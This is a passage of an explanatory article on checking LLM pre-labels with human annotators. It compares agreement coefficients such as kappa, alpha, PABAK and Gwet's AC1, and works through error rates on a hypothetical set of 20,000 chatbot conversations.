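# LLM pre-labels checked by human annotators: measuring agreement and deciding where human oversight must stay

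## What pre-labelling is and what checking it means

Categorical labelling means sorting items into a fixed set of categories under written rules. The items can be tweets, newspaper articles, patient records or conversations with a chatbot, and there may be as few as two categories. People did this work by hand for most of its history, and a good deal of empirical social science rests on it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do the same sorting from written instructions. In a common arrangement a model labels everything first, and people then check some or all of its labels. A category that the model assigns before any person has judged the item is a pre-label. A person who assigns categories, whether from scratch or by checking the model, is an annotator. (Social scientists say "coder", and much of the technical literature calls pre-labelling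 "pre-annotation".)

The written rules make up the codebook. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) includes the codebook used to label tweets about content moderation, the screening of what users post on social media. A tweet counted as relevant if it discussed, for example, a platform's moderation rules or a government's attempt to regulate them. Without a specific rule, a careful reader could defend either label for a tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter had marked as "disputed". Under the codebook, it was irrelevant because it was moderated content, not a comment on moderation.

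No codebook removes every such choice. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) describes the trade-off. Anyone can repeat a rule that counts keywords, but it usually misses the concept the researcher cares about. A rule that leaves room for judgement comes closer to the concept but lets annotators disagree. Some items therefore remain boundary cases that competent annotators could place in more than one category.

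### From raw items to finished data

A project usually begins with a draft codebook and a pilot. For *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a study of how people learn from chatbots, two researchers independently labelled the same set of conversations, known as an overlap. They then discussed the cases on which they differed, a step called adjudication. Once the codebook, prompt and output format were stable, they froze all three and ran the model over large collections of chat logs. A model, a prompt and a set of sampling options together make up one "coder", so changing any of them halfway would mean that a different coder labelled the second half of the data.

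Both the LLM and the human annotators now use the codebook. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), codebooks that LLMs revised with targeted expert input produced better model labels than one that experts had spent months revising. A codebook revised this way may be harder for people to use, which is a problem if they have to check the labels against it.

Checking takes two basic forms. In dependent verification, a person sees the pre-label and accepts or changes it. In independent coding, a person labels the item without seeing anyone else's label, including the model's. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) took the idea of dependent verification from survey research, where reviewers had long checked how others coded written answers. *CALICO* (2026) notes that annotation software such as Label Studio and Prodigy supports this kind of review.

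A small trial in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) shows why projects come to use dependent verification, in which annotators see the model's labels as they check them. Two annotators first reviewed a model's emotion and sentiment labels on 40 text fragments. Agreement between the annotators, and between them and the model, was 70% to 80%. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for the next 160 fragments. This saved time, but the slightly higher agreement is harder to interpret, because people who have seen an answer tend to move towards it (anchoring).

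How much people check varies just as widely. In the literature review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), researchers went through all 257 papers by hand, comparing every proposed tag with the text and the codebook and looking for tags the model had missed. A check that thorough produces the finished data, but more often the check only measures how well the model agrees with people. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers labelled 250 exchanges by hand, about 15% of their corpus, and the model's harmful/non-harmful labels matched theirs 86.8% of the time. If those 250 were typical, roughly one in eight of the unchecked labels would also differ from a person's.

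The cleanest version of this second use is an audit sample, a random sample of model-labelled items that people code independently to estimate the model's errors. Researchers compare the model's labels with reference labels, which they treat as correct. Ideally, reference labels come from independent coding followed by adjudication, but often they come from one person.

### Who works this way, and why

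Social scientists label speeches, news and social media posts. Hospitals employ medical coders to turn patient records into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) lists medicine among the fields that already use LLM annotation widely.

Content moderation has the largest volumes. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand more enforcement to AI systems, while people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. By June, LLMs had replaced about half of the company's human review requests, and the shift could save billions of dollars a year, according to a Financial Times story relayed in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta employees have since described the result as a mess, with systems that misread nuance,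 especially outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose labels counted as correct.

People who evaluate the safety of AI systems face a different difficulty because the behaviour they look for is rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations for signs that the assistant might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of them, so someone reading at random would find one case in about 1,300 conversations on average. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of the human ratings on a four-step scale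 from "none" to "severe". This standard is loose, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it on everything except the severe cases. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a test of how sixty models behave when a user pushes them, has a stricter design. Six LLMs code every transcript and must quote the passage that supports each code, and three people independently coded fifty of the transcripts to provide a human reference.

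Most of the appeal of pre-labelling is the low cost of LLM labels. A person who spends two minutes on each of 20,000 conversations needs 667 hours. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues paid less than $0.003 per LLM label, about a thirtieth of the price of crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). At that rate, 20,000 labels cost under $60. Conversations are longer than the tweets in that study and cost more to process, but prices have also dropped since then. Haman (2026) found in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that several good models could label 50,000 short posts for about one to five dollars.

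The claim that models outperform crowd workers goes back to the 2023 study in which Gilardi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the same codebook for 6,183 tweets and news articles. On texts where two trained student annotators had agreed, the model matched their label more often than the crowd workers did, by about 25 percentage points on average. Models have become far stronger since. Half of Haman's benchmark of posts about academic research is balanced across categories, and the other half consists of sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6% of the reference labels in the balanced half, while the best low-cost models of September 2025 matched 97–99% over the whole set. The benchmark contains only clear cases, because three stronger models supplied the reference labels and had to be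 unanimous. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers on tasks from 14 political science studies. Every model except the oldest agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and crowd workers did clearly worse. The students had no training round, so a practised team would probably have set a higher standard.

### Agreement, correctness and conclusions

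Whether annotators agree, whether their labels are correct, and whether a conclusion drawn from those labels holds are separate questions, and the answer can be good for one and bad for another.

Agreement is the easiest to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct labels. Researchers count how often two annotators chose the same category, or use a statistic such as kappa or alpha that discounts matches due to chance. But an annotator that makes the same mistake every time still agrees perfectly with itself. In the study by Gilardi and colleagues, two runs of the model at a low-randomness setting gave the same label 97% of the time on average, compared with 79% for pairs of trained annotators. Yet the model was right only 59% of the time on one task, judging whether tweets from 2023 were relevant. The prompt contained no examples of tweets about particular users being suspended,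 and the model misclassified those tweets.

Human annotators can also make the same mistake as each other or as the model. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) lists a message to which two human annotators did not apply a label that, on rereading, probably fit, and another to which the model and a human both applied a label that clearly seemed not to fit.

Low agreement doesn't reliably indicate poor quality either. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five LLMs apply 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the codes that two humans chose for a message overlapped by 0.52 on average, and those that a human and a model chose overlapped by 0.30. But an education researcher who compared the code sets without knowing their origin preferred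 the human version 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. One expert's preference doesn't establish which codes are correct, but it undermines the assumption that a model is wrong when it differs from the human coders.

Measuring whether pre-labels are correct requires reference labels, and the resulting accuracy figure depends on which items were checked. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, an LLM matched a human annotator on 92.4% of 2,959 labels. The researchers deliberately chose a sample with many rare cases, and they warn that the figure does not describe accuracy across the whole population of conversations.

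A conclusion is a statement about the whole collection, such as a share, a trend or a difference between groups. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), one researcher labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. The model had found 78% of the conversations that belonged in the "Expressing" category, but only 35% of those it put there belonged. Its count for that category in the checked sample was therefore more than twice the true one (0.78 divided by 0.35 is 2.2), so the study treats the published share as a noisy upper bound.

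Trends can mislead in the same way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07% a quarter earlier. The company attributes the apparent rise to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label its measurement samples. The labels may well have improved, but anyone who read the rise as a change in what users see would have been wrong.

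### A running example: 20,000 conversations

Suppose a safety team wants to know which of its 20,000 chatbot conversations contain harmful advice, and 1,000 of them do. The prevalence, or true share of items in the category, is then 5%. The team could not know this in advance, but we specify it here so that we can count every error. The model flags 80% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves 97% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity).

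| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 800 | 570 | 1,370 |
| Model does not flag | 200 | 18,430 | 18,630 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The model makes 200 + 570 = 770 errors, or 3.85%. Its accuracy of 96.15% is only slightly higher than the 95% that a program would score by never flagging anything. Among the 1,370 flagged conversations, 570, or 42%, are harmless. A team that counted flags would report that 6.85% of conversations contain harmful advice, over a third more than the true 5%. If the model had made 200 false flags and 200 misses, the count would have been exactly right even though 400 labels were wrong. Statisticians can use an audit sample to correct such a count without correcting the individual labels.

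A person reviewing the pre-labels can make two kinds of error, and Beck and colleagues define a rate for each. Undercorrection is accepting a wrong pre-label. Its rate is the share of wrong pre-labels (here 770) that the reviewer accepts, and one minus that rate is the detection rate. Overcorrection is changing a correct pre-label. Its rate is the share of correct pre-labels (here 800 + 18,430 = 19,230) that the reviewer changes.

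There are about 25 times as many correct pre-labels as wrong ones, so even a low overcorrection rate can add many errors. Suppose a reviewer reads everything and accepts 30% of the wrong pre-labels, leaving 231 errors and repairing 539. If the same reviewer also changes 1% of the correct pre-labels, that adds 192 errors, and the total falls from 770 to 423. At 3%, the reviewer adds 577 errors and the total is 808, so the team has paid for 20,000 readings and has more errors than the 770 the model produced alone.

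Reviewing only the 1,370 flagged conversations takes about 7% of the reading and leaves fewer than half as many errors as the full review, but it catches fewer harmful conversations. If the reviewer again misses 30% of wrong labels and overturns 3% of correct ones, 171 false flags remain and 24 true flags are wrongly cleared. The 200 harmful conversations that the LLM missed also stay mislabelled because nobody reads them, which brings the total to 395 errors. The finished data then label 776 of the 1,000 harmful conversations as harmful. The full review would correctly label 916, but it would also label 724 harmless conversations as harmful, compared with 171 here.

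## Measuring agreement between annotators on categories

An agreement figure compares two or more sets of labels for the same items, whether they come from two people, a person and a model, or a larger team. In the running example, suppose a human coder never errs, so their labels match the true labels. The human and the model then both label 800 conversations harmful and 18,430 harmless. The model alone flags another 570 as harmful, and the human alone flags another 200.

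### Percentage agreement and the correction for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items with matching labels. Because the human here never errs, it equals the model's accuracy, 96.15%. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many categories there are and how common each one is. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) illustrates both effects. Coders who pick labels at random, with equal odds, agree on half the items if there are two categories and on a third if there are three. If one of two categories covers 95% of the items, coders who assign it at that rate without reading anything still agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time.

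Chance-corrected coefficients remove this unearned part. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Nearly all the common coefficients then have the same form:

coefficient = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for anything worse. It also equals one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance, which is often easier to read. The coefficients differ in how they define chance.

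Cohen's kappa (1960) measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, where chance means that each assigns labels at random but at their own rates. The model flags 6.85% of conversations and the human flags 5%, so by chance they would both flag 0.0685 × 0.05 of them and both pass 0.9315 × 0.95. These add up to an expected agreement, Pe, of about 0.888. The observed agreement is 0.9615, so kappa is (0.9615 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888), or about 0.66. Chance would produce 2,233 disagreements, and there are 770, about a third as many.

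Scott's pi (1955) uses one set of rates for both annotators, pooled from all their labels. The pooled rate of "harmful" is 5.925%, so Pe is 0.05925² + 0.94075² = 0.889, and pi is also about 0.66. The two coefficients are close because the annotators flag at similar rates. When the rates differ, pi is always lower than kappa, because it counts the difference against the annotators, while kappa takes each annotator's rate as given. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders agree on 70 of 100 utterances, but one uses a category 40 times and the other 30. Kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341. The gap is small, but critics of kappa such as the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff argue that a standing difference in how readily two coders use a category is itself a failure of agreement.

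### Several annotators, missing labels and ordered categories

Three or more annotators can partly agree on an item. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, measures this by counting the pairs of annotators who chose the same category. If n annotators label an item and n_j of them choose category j, the item's agreement is the sum of n_j(n_j − 1) over all categories, divided by n(n − 1). When two of three people call a conversation harmful, only one of the three pairs matches, so the item scores 1/3. Po is the average over all items, and Pe is calculated from category rates pooled across annotators. The statistic therefore generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, despite its name. It requires the same number of labels for every item.

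Some projects treat the model as another annotator. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among two people and a model on labels for 96 papers. Because this kappa averages over the human–human pair and the two human–model pairs, agreement for each pair is also needed to tell whether the model disagrees with the people more than they disagree with each other.

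Krippendorff's alpha covers more designs. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

In Krippendorff's alpha, Do is the disagreement observed within items, and De is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows how to calculate alpha when some labels are missing. Each pair of labels within an item has weight 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of labels the item received. Every label therefore carries the same total weight, and items with only one label are excluded because they contain no pairs. In one worked example, four observers label twelve items and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty, and alpha is 0.743.

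Alpha pools the annotators' category rates, as Scott's pi does, and adds a correction for small samples because a label can't be paired with itself. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, incorrectly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and no labels are missing. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) derives the relation between alpha and pi and shows that the difference between them vanishes as the data grow. The difference is negligible with the 40,000 labels of the running example, where alpha is 0.655. It matters in Krippendorff's smallest example, where two observers agree on six of ten items and pi is 0.048, kappa 0.091 and alpha 0.095.

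For ordered categories, a coefficient should treat "mild" against "severe" as a worse mismatch than "mild" against "moderate". Weighted kappa does this by giving partial credit for near misses. On a four-category scale, a one-step disagreement counts a third as much as an end-to-end one with linear weights, and a ninth as much with quadratic weights. Alpha does the same through its distance function. For the four-observer data above, alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers. Because identical labels can give such different results, anyone who reports a weighted coefficient has to name the weights.

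*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure because of this range. Alpha is a sensible default when not every annotator labels every item. However, it behaves like kappa when one category dominates, which has led many researchers to look for alternatives.

### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that all categories are equally likely by chance. With k categories, Pe is 1/k and the coefficient is (k × Po − 1) / (k − 1). For two categories this is 2 × Po − 1, which gives 0.923 in the running example. PABAK therefore rescales percentage agreement without adding information. It has the same formula as S, a coefficient from 1954, and shares the weakness that Artstein and Poesio describe for S, which is that adding categories nobody uses raises the score.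 If the safety team's codebook had three more categories that never occurred, the same labels would score 0.952.

Gwet's AC1, from 2001, assumes that annotators guess only on hard items and that only guesses match by chance. It estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly annotators use the categories. For two categories with pooled rate p, the estimated share of guesses is 4p(1 − p). Half of those guesses would match, so Pe = 2p(1 − p). In the running example, Pe is 0.111 and AC1 is 0.957. AC2 is a version that adds weights for ordered categories.

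AC1's chance term depends on the annotators' rates through p, although *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), which compares a model with a person at selecting studies for a review, describes it as independent of them. As one category's share approaches 100%, pi's expected agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0.

| Measure | What chance means | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered categories | Running example |
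|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | No correction | Two, or an average over pairs | No | No | 96.15% |
| Cohen's kappa | Random labels at each annotator's own rates | Two | No | Weighted version | 0.655 |
| Scott's pi | Random labels at pooled rates | Two | No | No | 0.655 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Random labels at pooled rates | Any number, equal for every item | No | No | 0.655 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Random draws from the pool of all labels | Any number | Yes | Yes | 0.655 |
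| PABAK | All categories equally likely | Two, or an average over pairs | No | No | 0.923 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Random guesses on hard items only | Any number | Yes | AC2 | 0.957 |

### Why the measures diverge when one category is rare

The model in the running example scores 0.66 or 0.96, depending on the formula. The table below shows why by changing the prevalence or replacing the model with something useless. Each row compares 20,000 labels with the true ones. The last column, positive agreement, is the number of flags in matching pairs divided by the total number of flags in both sets of labels (for the running example, 2 × 800 / 2,370).

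| Labeller and prevalence | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, 5% harmful | 96.15% | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Calls everything harmless, 5% harmful | 95.0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Flags 5% at random, 5% harmful | 90.5% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The model, 50% harmful | 88.5% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| The model, 1% harmful | 96.8% | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

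In the three rows for the model, sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 97%. At 50% prevalence the coefficients coincide, because the model's labels are split almost evenly and every definition of chance agreement gives about one half. At 1% they differ widely, and kappa drops to 0.32 because the 594 false flags far outnumber the 160 true ones. A reader who saw only the kappas might conclude that the model had got worse, and one who saw only AC1 that it had improved slightly.

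Researchers call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and often treat it as a defect of kappa. They are partly right, because when expected agreement (Pe) is close to 1, kappa divides one small number by another, and a slight change in the labels can change kappa a lot. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of web pages that models sorted by topic and quality, includes a case where agreement and kappa rank two models in opposite orders. On the pages' education level, a large model agreed with the reference models 96% of the time and a small one 98%. Yet kappa was 0.88 for the large model, with expected agreement of 0.72, and 0.79 for the small one, with expected agreement of 0.91.

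The alternatives have a worse problem when the project is looking for the rare category. A program that calls everything harmless finds none of the 1,000 harmful conversations but gets an AC1 of 0.95, against 0.96 for the real model. A program that flags at random gets 0.90. Menzner and Leidner point out that, in general, AC1 and PABAK can be positive even when annotators label independently of each other at the same skewed rates.

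PABAK and AC1 can be high even when the annotators never flag the same conversation. In the running example, the human flags 1,000 conversations and the model 1,370, so they can disagree on at most 2,370. PABAK's chance level corresponds to 10,000 disagreements and AC1's to about 17,770, so even in this worst case PABAK would be 0.76 and AC1 would be 0.87, while kappa would be −0.06. Menzner and Leidner recommend calculating the lowest agreement possible given how often the annotators used each label. Without that minimum, a reader can't tell whether an AC1 of 0.87 reflects good agreement or is the lowest possible score.

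Agreement on the common category can still be useful. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers, who confirm something that matters when they leave a box unticked on a list of possible defects. But adding irrelevant animals to a list of what people might see in the rabbit–duck illusion raises agreement without showing whether they see the same animal. In Menzner and Leidner's own data, three annotators could assign any of 31 types of bias to a sentence from a news article. For one sentence, the first annotator chose two types, neither of which the other two annotators chose. Agreement on that sentence was still 89%, nearly all of it on types that nobody had chosen.

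The safety team's task is more like the animal example. Harmless labels have some value, but the team is trying to find harmful advice, and kappa or positive agreement reflects success at that far better than AC1.

### Three experts and the labels of AI-agent traces

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice. The study examined how LLM agents reason during scientific tasks, using traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps (as a hypothesis, a test or evidence, for example) and then the links between them. Three experts reviewed these labels in 25 traces, a case of dependent verification, and judged nearly all the labels correct.

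Agreement was 92.6%, PABAK 0.853 and Cohen's kappa 0.067, each averaged over pairs of experts and over steps and links. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to most labels being "correct". They rely on PABAK, which they interpret as confirming that disagreements are rare.

They are rare, but the published percentages are detailed enough to rebuild one of the tables, for the 542 steps that the first and second experts both reviewed. The first expert rejected 39 labels and the second rejected 4. They disagreed on 43, which is 39 plus 4, so they rejected none of the same labels.

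| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert accepts | 499 | 4 | 503 |
| First expert rejects | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Total | 538 | 4 | 542 |

For this pair, agreement is 92.1%, PABAK 0.841 and kappa −0.014. PABAK could not have been lower given how many labels each expert rejected. The links show the same pattern, as the first expert rejected 56 and the second rejected one, with none in common. The first and third experts' rejections overlapped somewhat, and their kappas were 0.197 for steps and 0.233 for links.

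Kappa isn't a fair test of these experts either. If all four of the second expert's rejections had been among the first expert's 39, kappa would still have been below 0.2, because the first expert rejected so many more labels than the second. The data support the claim that experts seldom object to the model's labels, but they include too few shared rejections to establish whether experts can agree on which labels are wrong. A second sample with a higher share of doubtful labels would have been more informative.

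The study also reports that experts agreed with the model 95.7% of the time, more than they agreed with one another, and presents this as evidence that the model works within the range of expert judgement. The design almost guarantees this result, because agreeing with the model only means accepting its label. If two experts reject different labels, each expert's agreement with the model is reduced only by that expert's own rejections, but their agreement with each other is reduced by both experts' rejections. Tests of whether a model can replace a person need experts who label without seeing the model's answers.

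The gain from revising the instructions should also be interpreted cautiously. After two experts refined the model's prompts, agreement among the reviewers rose from 85.8% to 92.6%, and their agreement with the model rose from 89.3% to 95.7%. (The first pair of figures is described as PABAK in one passage of the study, but 92.6% is listed as plain agreement in its table.) Better definitions may have helped the reviewers agree. But if the model produced fewer objectionable labels, the reviewers had fewer to reject, and that alone would raise their agreement.

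Other recent studies handle skewed judgements similarly. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from LLMs, had people check translations into Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The checkers accepted almost everything, and the study reports only PABAK, at 0.97 to 1.00. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, kappa was exactly 0 where one annotator had given every item the same label, because a constant label makes observed and expected agreement equal whatever the other annotator does. The study cites high agreement and AC1 as signs of strong reliability, but both would also be high for an annotator who wasn't paying attention, as they are for the program that never flags anything.

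### Where the benchmarks come from

The best-known scale for judging whether a coefficient is good enough is in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). It calls negative values of kappa "poor", values from 0 to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch chose these bands to keep their wording consistent in one example, in which two neurologists sorted the records of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans by how likely multiple sclerosis was. They call the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but offer them as useful benchmarks for discussing that example. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". The paper does not link any band to the harm that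 disagreement would do to a diagnosis or a study. The University of York page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes a later version by the statistician Douglas Altman as a slight adaptation of the same bands, and says that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for.

The other common rule accepts data at 0.800 or above and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the upper figure to page 147 of Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, where he remarks that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. This gives a practical reason for the threshold, but only for correlating two variables when reliability is measured with alpha and coding errors are random. Carletta's influential 1996 article on agreement in computational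 linguistics extended the rule to kappa-like statistics.

Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to test how well a kappa threshold works when the labels will train a classifier. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels in five categories, then corrupted the labels to produce kappas between 0 and 1. Some simulated coders made random mistakes, and others overused the rarest category. A neural network was trained on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested on the rest. With random mistakes, the network did better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low kappas. With an overused category, the test could overstate the network's performance, because the test labels contained the same bias the network had learned. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the real pattern in the data was very strong, but it could happen above 0.8 when the pattern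 was weak. No single kappa threshold therefore protects against both random mistakes and overused categories.

In the running example, the kappa of 0.66 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but just too low for even tentative conclusions under the 0.667 rule. A researcher who applied Landis and Koch's bands to AC1 would call the same labels "almost perfect". If prevalence were 50% and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, kappa would rise to 0.77, above the 0.667 threshold, but the number of flags would be 17% below the true number of harmful conversations. If the model had instead made 200 false flags and 200 misses at 5% prevalence, kappa would be 0.79 and the count would be exactly right. Researchers therefore can't tell from a kappa near 0.8 whether a total based on the labels is accurate.

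It is better to choose the measure according to how the labels will be used. If the team will report a total, it needs to know whether false positives and false negatives cancel out. If it will act on individual conversations, it needs to know what share of the harmful ones were missed. In *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), Krippendorff advises testing reliability for the "distinctions that matter" (quoted in Reidsma and Carletta).

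### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of counts, with one annotator's categories as rows and the other's as columns. A yes-or-no label takes four numbers, and readers can calculate every coefficient in this section from the table. They can also see whether one annotator flags more than the other, which no single coefficient shows. For several annotators, a table for each pair serves the same purpose.

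Calculating agreement separately for each category resolves the paradox. In the running example, positive agreement is 0.68 and negative agreement, the same calculation for "harmless", is 0.98, so the two coders agree very well about harmless conversations and only moderately about harmful ones. With more categories, the same breakdown shows which ones have low agreement, which matters because an overall coefficient can easily hide a rare category on which annotators hardly agree at all.

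The project should choose its main coefficient before anyone sees the results. Menzner and Leidner recommend this, along with at least one alternative as a check, because anyone choosing afterwards will be tempted to pick the highest value. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa for every pair of judges, and plain agreement, because almost every answer to some safety evaluation questions is "no". The calculation should use labels assigned before any discussion, and the report should say whether annotators could see each other's labels or the model's, because shared suggestions can raise agreement.

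A coefficient estimated from a sample needs a confidence interval. The bootstrap works for all of these coefficients. It draws as many items as the sample contains, with replacement, recalculates the coefficient, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the safety team compared labels on a random 400 conversations, about 20 would be harmful, and the 95% interval for kappa would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. That range covers both "moderate" and "substantial" agreement, so reporting only 0.66 would greatly overstate the precision. When many labels come from one document, as in the agent traces, the bootstrap should redraw whole documents. The 2,492 comparisons in that study come from only 25 traces, and labels within a trace are likely to share the same difficulties.

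### Agreement without correctness, and disagreement without error

Suppose the safety team's codebook doesn't mention dangerous advice about dieting, and 250 of the 1,000 harmful conversations contain no other harm. Two careful annotators who follow the codebook will mark all 250 as harmless. They could agree on every conversation, with a kappa of 1, and still miss a quarter of the harmful ones. Artstein and Poesio compare this to witnesses who share a prejudice and give the same wrong account.

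James lists several other ways agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Tight deadlines push annotators towards superficial judgements, which may coincide. Experts with similar backgrounds may share blind spots. Guidelines can be so simple that annotators apply them consistently but fail to capture the concept. Evidence that the labels are correct has to come from outside the comparison, for instance from an external record, someone with different expertise, or a close reading of items on which everyone agreed.

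Low agreement may come from carelessness or poor training, but it may also come from the codebook. Reidsma and Carletta give the example of a speaker who says "Yeah". One coder may habitually treat it as agreement and another as a sign that the listener is still following. They disagree because the rule doesn't define the boundary between the two categories, not because either coder is careless. In the table of counts, disagreements of this kind are concentrated in one cell, and one annotator uses a category much more often than the other. If the team adds a rule and fresh annotators then agree on new items, the codebook was probably at fault.

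Some disagreement remains after any rewriting because people see the item differently. James cites research that found that people in different countries differ greatly in which English posts they label as hate speech. Forcing everyone to give the same answer to a question like that would raise kappa but discard part of the finding. Keeping the distribution of labels for each item and reporting who chose each label makes more sense. Whether the safety team should do this depends on its definition of harm. If "harmful" means that the advice contradicts medical guidance, two annotators who disagree can check that guidance. If it means that a reasonable user would be upset, a three-to-two split among five annotators may be the most accurate label possible for the conversation.

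## Reviewing the model's label or coding without seeing it

Whether annotators all see the same suggested label or work without seeing one affects what their agreement means, which errors the checking removes, and whether anyone can work out how many are left. Statistical offices faced this choice decades before LLMs. Clerks assigned numeric codes to written answers on census forms and death certificates, as a model now assigns labels, and other clerks checked the codes. The coding for Sweden's 1970 census alone took more than 300 person-years (Lyberg, 1986, *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*).

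### One person reviews every pre-label

The simplest design is dependent verification of every conversation by one reviewer. Three rates determine how many errors remain: the share of pre-labels that are wrong (e), the reviewer's detection rate (d) and the reviewer's overcorrection rate (o). With two categories, changing a wrong label always makes it right, so

remaining error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

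Here e(1 − d) is the share of labels that were wrong and stayed wrong, and (1 − e)o is the share that were right until the reviewer changed them. With more than two categories, the true figure can be higher, because a reviewer may replace one wrong label with another.

In the running example, the model's error rate e is 3.85%, or 770 of 20,000 labels. A reviewer who catches half of these errors and never changes a correct label will change 385 labels and accept 19,615, or 98.1%. If the safety team reports this acceptance rate as the model's accuracy, it overstates the true figure of 96.15% and hides the 385 errors the reviewer missed.

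The team can't correct this figure without knowing d, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches. The same 385 changes could come from a reviewer who caught all of the model's 385 errors or from an inattentive reviewer who caught a tenth of 3,850 errors.

Reviewing corrects a share e × d of all labels and introduces errors into a share (1 − e) × o, so it helps only while o is below ed/(1 − e). This break-even point is 2.0% in the running example, and it falls as models improve. With the same detection rate of 50%, it is 5.6% for a model that gets 10% of labels wrong and 0.5% for one that gets 1% wrong. A reviewer who was improving the data can therefore start making them worse when the team switches to a better model, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

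The break-even point also depends on which label the reviewer is checking. Of the 1,370 flagged conversations, 570 are harmless. A reviewer who catches half of those removes 285 errors, and would have to wrongly clear 36% of the 800 true flags to cancel the gain. Of the 18,630 unflagged conversations, only 200 are harmful. A reviewer who catches half of those removes 100 errors, and would cancel the gain by wrongly flagging just 0.54% of the 18,430 harmless ones. The team could reasonably let reviewers clear a flag freely but require them to quote the harmful passage before they add one.

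### Detection rates in census and death-record coding

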